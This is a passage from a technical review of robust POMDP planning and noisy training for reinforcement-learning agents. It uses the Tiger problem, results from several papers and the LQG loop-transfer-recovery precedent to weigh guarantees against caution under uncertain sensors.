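Bovy and colleagues show that the guaranteed value can depend on whether nature sees the agent's latest action before it chooses. In their example, the best guarantee is 30 if it does and 150 if it does not. A simple bet with the same two values shows why (own construction). Action a wins 300 with probability p, action b wins 300 with probability 1 − p, and nature chooses p between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it sets p to 0.1 against a and 0.9 against b, so the agent wins 10% of the time, for an average of 30. If nature chooses first, an agent that picks either action with equal probability wins half the time whatever p is, for an average of 150.

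The guarantee can also fall if nature may change its choice during a run. Planners differ on whether nature may do this and on whether it moves before or after the agent. According to Bovy and colleagues, nature moves after the agent in Osogami's method and may choose again at every step. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020), nature moves first and keeps its choice.

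A badly calibrated sensor fits the assumptions of Cubuktepe and colleagues better than Osogami's, because its error rate does not change in response to the agent's actions. Osogami's assumptions give nature more options, so his guarantee also holds for such a sensor, but it may be lower than necessary. In Tiger, with accuracies from 0.70 to 0.90, both sets of assumptions give a guarantee of −7.7, because 0.70 is nature's best choice at every step.

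Bovy and colleagues use an equilibrium argument to prove that a best guaranteed value exists for any robust POMDP with a fixed number of steps. They leave open whether the argument extends to discounted problems that never end.

### Pessimistic iterative planning

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) fits a finite-state controller to one model from the set, finds the model in which that controller does worst, then repeats both steps starting from that model.

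In Tiger, with accuracies from 0.70 to 0.90, the procedure could start at 0.80. The best controller for 0.80 waits for a lead of three. Its worst value in the set is −12.7, at an accuracy of 0.70, so 0.70 becomes the next planning model. The best controller for 0.70 waits for a lead of four. Its worst model is again 0.70, so the search ends with a guaranteed value of −7.7.

Larger problems require approximations. In each round, the program of Galesloot and colleagues quickly computes an approximate policy for the current model and records its actions in 256 simulated runs of up to 200 steps. It trains a recurrent neural network to imitate these actions, then groups the network's memory states into a small number of clusters, which become the nodes of a controller. Because the controller is finite, the program can calculate a guaranteed value for it without simulation. It then solves a linear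 program to select the model for the next round. The program runs for at most 50 rounds and keeps the controller with the best guarantee.

The guarantee may be lower than necessary because its calculation lets nature use different probabilities at different nodes. The linear program instead requires one fixed probability for each transition, because the next round of planning needs an ordinary POMDP.

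The rounds may never converge. In the bet with actions a and b, a planner that considers only fixed actions would switch between them forever, because the worst-case model for each makes the other look better. It would never find the random choice that guarantees 150. Galesloot and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum if every new controller improves on the last and every new model is the worst case, but their neural network does not guarantee that each controller improves.

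#### Results

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems with between 4,261 and 13,552 states. One is aircraft collision avoidance, and the other three are grids in which the agent avoids patrols, evades a pursuer or intercepts another robot. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and a crash or other bad outcome adds a further 100.

The uncertain probabilities in these experiments all concern movement. For example, the pilot responds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Bovy and colleagues show that a designer can rewrite an uncertain sensor as uncertain transitions in a larger model, so the method should also apply to sensor errors, but the experiments do not test this.

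The table shows the median worst-case cost over 20 training runs, where lower is better. Both training methods used the same approximate planner and clustering method. The lower bound is the best possible worst-case cost for an agent that sees the state.

| Problem | Lower bound | Trained on pessimistic models | Trained on the middle of the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 102.95 | 105.91 |
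| Avoiding patrols | 18.05 | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evading a pursuer | 31.19 | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercepting a robot | 16.99 | 79.71 | 110.47 |

When the planner is only approximate, planning for the worst case does not always improve worst-case performance. Training on pessimistic models helped a lot with interception and a little with aircraft, but it gave worse guarantees for avoiding patrols and evading a pursuer. A better clustering method lowered the resulting policies' cost to 18.51 for avoiding patrols and 56.20 for interception. For evading a pursuer, the cost was 37.61, still above the 36.64 from training on the middle of the intervals. Galesloot and colleagues conclude that ignoring the uncertainty may be good enough in that problem.

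The approximate planner behind most of these results assumes that the agent will see the state after one more step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. In Tiger, such a planner opens a door as soon as the belief exceeds 0.9. At an accuracy of 0.70, this happens at a lead of three, so the procedure would end with a guarantee of −12.7 instead of −7.7. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that this weakness may explain the high costs in the interception problem, where the agent must search for its target.

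Pessimistic training also usually took longer. In the aircraft problem, it took almost three hours, compared with 42 minutes for training on the middle of the intervals.

### Optimising a controller directly

Cubuktepe and colleagues require the controller to perform well in every model in the set, rather than alternating between controllers and models. This requirement gives infinitely many constraints, which they replace with a finite number of equivalent ones. The resulting problem is still too hard to solve exactly, so their method improves the controller through a series of linear approximations. After each one, it calculates the controller's true worst-case value and rejects the change if this value has not improved.

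The designer has to choose the number of nodes in advance, and more nodes can make the result worse. When Galesloot and colleagues ran this method on the aircraft problem, the worst-case cost was 116.03 with three nodes and 116.58 with nine, compared with a median of 103.30 for their own method. In the interception problem, however, the three-node controller did better than their method.

In one test by Cubuktepe and colleagues, a spacecraft has to complete an orbit without coming close to other objects. The probabilities that it switches to the intended orbit and that its sensor locates objects correctly can each be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. When planning ignored this uncertainty, the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points in the uncertain model. Robust policies, which account for the uncertainty, took about ten times as long to compute. Because the orbit changes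 are uncertain as well as the sensor, the test does not show how much of the benefit comes from guarding against sensor errors.

### The price of caution

A robust policy gives up some reward under the likely models to limit the agent's losses under the unlikely ones. The table shows this trade-off in Tiger for sets of sensor accuracies with different lower bounds. The ordinary policy is planned for an assumed accuracy of 0.85.

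| Lowest accuracy in the set | Lead at which the robust agent opens | Guaranteed value | Ordinary policy's worst value | Robust policy's value if the accuracy is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.5 | −20.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.70 | 4 | −7.7 | −45.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.60 | 8 | −17.8 | −108.6 | −6.6 |

Protecting against every accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 guarantees at least −7.7, but the agent earns 8.6 instead of 19.4 if the accuracy is actually 0.85. It gives up much of that reward for little extra protection. An agent that waits for a lead of three would earn −12.7 at an accuracy of 0.70, only 5.0 points less than the robust agent, and 16.3 at 0.85, 7.7 points more. Extending the lower end of the set from 0.80 to 0.75, however, doesn't reduce the reward at 0.85, because the policy stays the same.

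The max-min objective produces such cautious policies because it depends only on the value in the worst model. At an accuracy of 0.90, the robust agent gets 12.5 when it could have got 33.1, but the objective ignores this loss. A designer can instead minimise the largest regret in the set. Over accuracies from 0.70 to 0.90, the largest regret is 38.0 for a lead of two, 11.1 for a lead of three and 20.6 for a lead of four. Minimising it therefore gives a lead of three, the same policy as planning for 0.80. However, calculating regret requires the best value in each model, which a designer can rarely find in large problems. The designer could also average over the possible sensors, but this requires a probability for each of them.

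### Choosing the set

Kraske and colleagues object that robust planners need an uncertainty set specified in advance, while designers often lack precise intervals. If labelled data are available, a confidence interval is a natural choice. Suppose 85% of the labelled reports in Tiger are correct. With 100 reports, the 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.92, and the robust policy waits for a lead of three. The lower end must exceed 0.834 for a lead of two to be the robust choice, which takes about 1,900 reports. The interval reflects only sampling error, so the designer has to widen it to allow for later drift.

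Separate intervals for each probability can also include combinations the designer knows are impossible. A shifted microphone might be less accurate on the left only when it is more accurate on the right. If each side has its own interval, the worst case can still combine the lowest accuracy on both sides, and the agent gives up some performance to guard against a sensor that cannot exist. A set of specific models avoids this. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* gives the example of a robot that has to cope with every possible position of a rock that may block its path.

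Cubuktepe and colleagues, like Galesloot and colleagues, require every transition to be possible in all the models in the set or in none. The set can therefore exclude errors that the assumed model rules out, as in the analysis by Kraske and colleagues.

### When the truth lies outside the set

The guarantee holds only for models in the set. In Tiger, the return falls gradually below the guaranteed value if the sensor is slightly less accurate than the lower end of the set. At a true accuracy of 0.60, the agent that planned for accuracies down to 0.70 gets −28.4, which is well below the guaranteed −7.7 but much better than the ordinary agent's −108.6.

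The failure can be more serious in other problems. Cubuktepe and colleagues computed policies for an aircraft that must avoid an intruder whose probability of accelerating in a particular direction lies within an interval. The policy planned for an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 had a worst-case success probability of only 0.55 when the actual interval was 0.2 to 0.8. Policies planned for the correct interval had worst-case success probabilities of at least 0.76 in all three cases they tested.

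Widening the interval does not help if the error is in something other than the accuracy of single reports. When an echo in Tiger repeats the first report until a door opens, that accuracy stays well inside the set from 0.70 to 0.90. But the robust agent scores −39.8, less than if it never opened a door. It does better than the ordinary agent, which scores −54.8, only because it waits longer between openings. It still opens the tiger's door in 15% of its games, because the extra reports add no information.

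## Noise during training, as a remedy and as a test

Robust planners need a written set of models. Many agents instead learn by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), and they learn from their rewards how much to trust each reading. A designer who doubts the sensor can make the simulated readings noisier, so that the agent learns to act on less reliable readings. Repeating the training at several noise levels also shows how large a sensor error must be to change the agent's behaviour. Tiger figures without a named source are this report's own calculations, using the formula for an agent that opens a door at a fixed lead.

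### Fixed, randomised and adversarial noise

With fixed noise, the simulated sensor has the same error rate in every training episode, so the learner looks for the policy π with the highest value V(π, M) in a single model M. In a Tiger simulator with an accuracy of 0.85, flipping one report in 14 at random lowers the accuracy to 0.80. If training succeeds, the agent waits for a lead of three, just as it would if a planner had assumed 0.80. Fixed noise is therefore another way of planning for a worse sensor, and it backfires in the same problems.

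Domain randomisation draws a new sensor at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The learner maximises the average of V(π, M) over the draws. Adversarial training adds an opponent that learns which errors most reduce the current policy's value. Like robust planning, adversarial training aims for the best worst-case value, but it gives no guarantee because the policy and the opponent are both learned only approximately.

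Suppose the accuracy in Tiger is 0.70, 0.80 or 0.90, each with equal probability, and an adversary may choose any of the three.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Accuracy 0.70 | Accuracy 0.80 | Accuracy 0.90 | Average | Training that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −45.7 | 1.7 | 33.1 | −3.6 | Fixed noise at 0.90 |
| 3 | −12.7 | 9.0 | 22.0 | 6.1 | Fixed noise at 0.80, or randomised |
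| 4 | −7.7 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 | Fixed noise at 0.70, or adversarial |

Randomised training produces a lead of three only because of the probabilities used to draw the sensor's accuracy. If the accuracy were 0.90 in more than about 65% of episodes, with the rest split equally among the other accuracies, a lead of two would have the highest average, and the agent would get −45.7 whenever it had the poorest sensor.

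How often the simulator draws a sensor accuracy also matters. If it drew a new one for every report, the learner would in effect face one sensor with an accuracy of 0.80. It would still choose a lead of three, but it would score 9.0 in training and an average of only 6.1 on real sensors, which each keep their own accuracy. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) reports a related problem with averaging, in which a single POMDP that blended ten candidate models was not always an adequate substitute for the ten.

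### What memory adds

An agent that keeps the same sensor for a whole episode can learn how accurate the sensor is without seeing the tiger. The first two reports of a game agree 58% of the time at an accuracy of 0.70, 68% at 0.80 and 82% at 0.90. A policy that remembers earlier games can use how often the reports agreed to change the lead it waits for. If it knew the accuracy from the start, it would average 11.5 over the three sensors instead of 6.1.

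Learning the accuracy takes time. Suppose the agent begins with a lead of three and hears no contradictory report in its first three games. The probability that the accuracy is 0.90 has then risen from 33% to 67%, and switching to a lead of two is worth 18.6, compared with 15.8 for staying at three. But twelve steps have passed, and discounting has reduced the weight of later rewards to 54%. Even the best sensor produces such a start only 39% of the time. An agent that switches only after such a start gains 0.3 points on average.

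Memory is worth more when the agent uses the same sensor for a long time. Without discounting, an agent with a fixed lead of three earns 0.43 points per step, averaged over the three sensors, while one that has learned its sensor's accuracy earns 0.71 (own calculation). To develop the ability to learn a sensor's accuracy, the agent needs training episodes that last many games with the same sensor, and a memory that carries over between games.

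### Rail maintenance with uncertain parameters

*POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning* (Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues, 2023) applied domain randomisation to the maintenance of Swiss railway track. The ground under the track is in one of four hidden conditions. Every six months, a measuring vehicle gives a noisy indication of the condition, and the operator chooses between doing nothing, compacting the ballast, and replacing the track and its foundation. The team used 62 series of measurements to estimate a distribution of plausible transition and observation probabilities. Each training episode covered 25 years and used one set of probabilities drawn from this distribution.

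The resulting agent and one trained only on the average parameters each ran through 100,000 simulations with randomly drawn models. The average cost was 14,648 with randomised training and 14,901 without it. The gap is more than four standard errors, so the first policy is better, but only by 1.7%. Each figure comes from the best network saved during training, so the figures do not show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

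The test probably leaves out most of the harm a wrong sensor model can do. Both agents act on a belief, and the published pseudocode appears to update that belief with the current simulation's parameters, which a real operator would not know. In Tiger, updating the belief correctly was enough to remove the regret at all six accuracies, so randomised training would have had no regret left to reduce.

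A simpler planner from the group's earlier paper, *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning* (2022), did slightly better than both networks, with an average cost of 14,526. It also accounts for the whole distribution of parameters. It assigns no value to gathering information, but this probably matters little here because the measurements arrive whatever the operator does.

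Arcieri and colleagues also trained networks that received raw measurements instead of beliefs. With the average parameters, the cost was 14,677 for the network that received beliefs, 17,196 for a transformer given the whole history and 18,167 for a recurrent network given only the last three measurements. Learning to interpret a sensor from scratch was less effective than applying Bayes' rule with the correct model. The comparison doesn't show which approach would do better if the model were wrong.

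### When training noise hurts the learner

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that agents trained without noise sometimes did better in noisy tests than agents trained with the same noise. They used 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout and averaged each result over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. But the noise was in the transition function, so characters sometimes made moves that the normal rules forbid. The agents always saw the true state of the game, so the result is not evidence about sensor noise.

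The best policy for a noisy game is, by definition, at least as good in that game as any policy learned elsewhere, so the noise-trained agents must have lost because their training did not find it. Bono and colleagues link the result to exploration. The agents trained without noise did well when both groups had tried similar actions in the same states, and worse when the noise led to situations they had never encountered. However, the correlations seem to have the wrong sign. The text implies that a larger difference in exploration should go with a smaller advantage for noise-free training, but the coefficients are positive, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong.

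In Tiger, an agent trained without sensor noise would open a door after the first report, because perfect reports give it no reason to listen twice. At an accuracy of 0.85, this policy scores −73.6 instead of 19.4.

Noise in the observations can slow learning. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) added random errors to the 64 distance readings of a simulated robot, with the same noise in training and testing. Two existing learning methods improved a little under mild noise and failed as it grew, while the paper's own method kept learning longer. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained with noise and tested without it still completed their main task well but did noticeably worse on a secondary goal.

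How designers add the noise also matters. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) trained software agents that call tools for a user, exposing them to ambiguous instructions and faulty tool results. This improved their performance in noisy and clean tests. Removing the noise lowered all four scores in the paper's comparison, but adding noise without the method's controls lowered them more.

Input noise also cannot correct faults elsewhere in the simulator. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) trained agents to play the game Boxing inside simulators learned from data. Adding noise to the images in both training and testing improved one baseline agent, but that agent still scored far below the imitation policy it started from. The other baseline lost the gain it had made without noise. Each result comes from a single training run. The paper suggests that the policy drifts towards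 actions that the learned simulator overrates, and noisier images do not correct that error.

### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, let an adversary replace the true state s with a false reading from a permitted set B(s). The world continues from the true state, but the agent acts on the false reading. They prove that the resulting loss is at most

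α × the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ),

where ŝ is any permitted reading for s, and α = 2[1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. The bound suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the policy during training if a small change in the reading causes a large change in its actions.

The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The random noise and the attacks had the same maximum size.

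| Training | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 |
| Attacks on half of the steps | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Penalty for abrupt changes in action | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |

Simply attacking the agent during training ruined its performance, even without noise, whereas the penalty helped under all three conditions. Random noise did much less damage than a deliberate attack of the same size, so results against an adversary don't reliably predict the loss from an ordinary faulty sensor. The size of that loss is uncertain, because a follow-up paper reports a larger loss from random noise for the ordinary Hopper agent, which earned a reward of 2,101.

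The penalty suits sensors whose errors are small shifts in a continuous reading. Tiger has only two reports, and an agent that reacted to both in the same way could not use them to choose a door. An adversary that could choose either report could also remove all information, and the agent could then do no better than listen forever, for a return of −20.

The follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), shows that if the adversary's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP in which the false readings follow a particular observation model. In a small grid world, a standard POMDP solver found an eight-node controller that almost cancelled out the attack. For larger problems, the agent and the adversary take turns learning.

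This alternating training worked better when the agent had a memory. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an agent with memory (a recurrent network) but ordinary training scored −513 under the strongest attack. Alternating training scored 33 without memory and 716 with it, and adding the penalty for abrupt changes raised the score to 3,765. Memory did little by itself because ordinary training did not reward the agent for using it against false readings. Each score is from the agent with median robustness among the 21 trained with that method.

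*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that can use their whole history. It proves that in some problems no single policy, even one with unlimited memory, is the most robust from every starting state. It also gives the first algorithm that approximates the best policy for a given starting distribution. The algorithm turns the problem into a game in which only the adversary sees the state.

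Later work has extended these methods. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adapts them to learners that reuse old experience. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a smoothness penalty made vehicles that collect data from sensors perform slightly worse without noise and slightly better with it.

Noise can also help prove a guarantee. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) adds normally distributed noise to what the agent sees. An attack then only shifts the centre of an already wide distribution. If the shift is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the distributions with and without the attack differ by only 4% in total variation (own calculation), which limits the attack's effect on each action.

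### Recurrent policies at different noise levels

*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared policies with and without memory for choosing drug doses in a simulated patient. Both kinds performed similarly when they had full observations. The paper then hid the number of healthy cells and added noise to the other observations. The best recurrent method's score fell only from 388.8 to 380.4, while the methods without memory did much worse and varied far more between training runs. Because the paper made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much of the benefit of memory came from filtering the noise.

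A noisy sensor can also be worse than none. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) tested this with a recurrent policy for a small walking robot, gradually increasing the noise in the joint readings and comparing the robot's gait with its gait when those readings were set to zero. The noise measured on the real robot was 0.101 radians for joint positions and 3.17 radians per second for joint speeds. The deployed policy used joint readings predicted by a learned model of the motors instead of feedback from the real joints.

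### Retraining as a sensitivity test

Retraining at several noise levels shows how far the sensor has to change before a different policy becomes better, which the designer can't learn from running one finished policy. The levels should be close together around the assumed accuracy and extend to the poorest plausible sensor. At each level, the designer trains several agents from different random seeds, because a change between levels means little if agents trained at the same level differ just as much.

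The designer then runs every policy at every level of true accuracy and records the results in a grid of assumed against true accuracy. The designer checks the diagonal, where the two are equal, for training failures like those in the games of Bono and colleagues.

Next, the designer feeds all the policies the same recorded observations and notes where their actions change. Returns alone are a poor way to find this point, because the old and new policies have almost the same value there. In Tiger at an accuracy of 0.84, the returns of policies that require a lead of two and a lead of three differ by only about one point, which would take thousands of rollouts to detect. The designer can tell them apart immediately by presenting two agreeing reports and checking whether the agent opens a door.

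In Tiger, the best lead switches from three to two at an accuracy of about 0.834. This is 0.016 below the assumed 0.85, so the designer knows before deployment that a small calibration error would make the policy suboptimal. The distance to the switch does not show how serious the error would be, since the regret is zero at the switch itself. In the grid, the regret of the policy trained at 0.85 reaches 38.0 at an accuracy of 0.70.

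A policy trained at 0.80 tolerates more error in the sensor model. A lead of four becomes better than a lead of three only when the real sensor is below about 0.745, and even at 0.70 the regret is only 5.0. A designer could therefore train at 0.80, or collect more calibration data to find out whether the real sensor is above or below 0.834.

#### Errors unlike the training noise

The test covers only the kind of error that the designer simulates. In Tiger, the agent from randomised training, which uses a lead of three, scores −45.4 if an echo repeats the first report until a door opens. None of the training sensors repeated reports in this way.

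An agent that has learned to judge its sensor can do even worse. With the echo, the sensor's reports never contradict each other within a game, which in training was a sign of the best sensor. The agent would therefore eventually switch to a lead of two, which gives −54.8. Its memory helps with sensors from the training range, but makes it more confident in a sensor that repeats its mistakes.

Constant offsets cause a similar problem for robots. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, trained recurrent policies for a robot hand that fits two objects together, such as a plunger and a syringe. In training, the estimated object positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Performance stayed above 60% on the paper's scale when random errors were three times as large. But with a large constant offset, the syringe policy did worse than one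 that received no information about the objects' positions.

Averaging successive readings reduces random errors but not a constant offset. If an object stays still, the average of nine independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but an offset of 3 centimetres stays the same however many readings are averaged. The designer can include errors that persist across readings by drawing a random offset at the start of each training episode, or by making some simulated sensors repeat earlier readings, but only if they have thought of those errors beforehand.

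### The precedent in control engineering

Control engineers met the same problem in the 1970s. For a system with linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost, the optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and a rule that sets the control in proportion to the estimate. This design is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. If the controller can see the true state, the optimal rule keeps the system stable even when the motor is considerably weaker or stronger than assumed. These tolerances are called stability margins. Chen and Tomizuka explain in their lecture notes, *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)*, that the margins are no longer guaranteed once the filter is added.

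*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that these regulators have no guaranteed stability margins. Its counterexample has two state variables, one control and one measurement. The margins become arbitrarily small when the design penalises state errors heavily and assumes strong random disturbances.

Setting both of these design parameters to 60 gives an example (own calculation). If the controller receives the true state, the system is stable for any motor strength above 0.2 times the assumed value. If it receives the Kalman filter's estimate instead, the system is stable only between 0.93 and 1.01 times that value. A sensor that reads too high has the same effect as a motor that is too strong, since both scale the signal in the control loop. A sensor that reads just over 1% too high would therefore make the system unstable, even with an optimal controller.

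Loop transfer recovery repairs the design by adding fictitious noise when computing the filter. Ursu and Toader (2026) describe the noise settings as free parameters that the engineer chooses to restore the behaviour of a controller with access to the true state. The usual choice is a random disturbance that enters through the motor. The filter then gives less weight to its predictions and more to measurements.

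In Doyle's example, fictitious noise with an intensity of 17,160 at the motor widens the stable range to between 0.39 and 1.65 times the assumed strength. However, the filter then passes on more of the real sensor noise, because its largest gain rises from 10 to 150. The fictitious noise also has to enter in the right place. Adding the same amount to the disturbance already in the model, which acts on both state variables, would lower the upper limit from 1.01 to 1.0008 (own calculation).

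The same method works in Tiger. Suppose an agent assumes a sensor accuracy of 0.85 and also assumes, wrongly, that the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each report. After two agreeing reports, its belief is 0.953 instead of 0.970, which is below the original plan's commitment point of 0.960. The agent therefore listens again, and a third agreeing report raises its belief to 0.973. The fictitious movement reduces the weight of old reports, but the agent still gives each new report too much weight if the sensor is worse than assumed.
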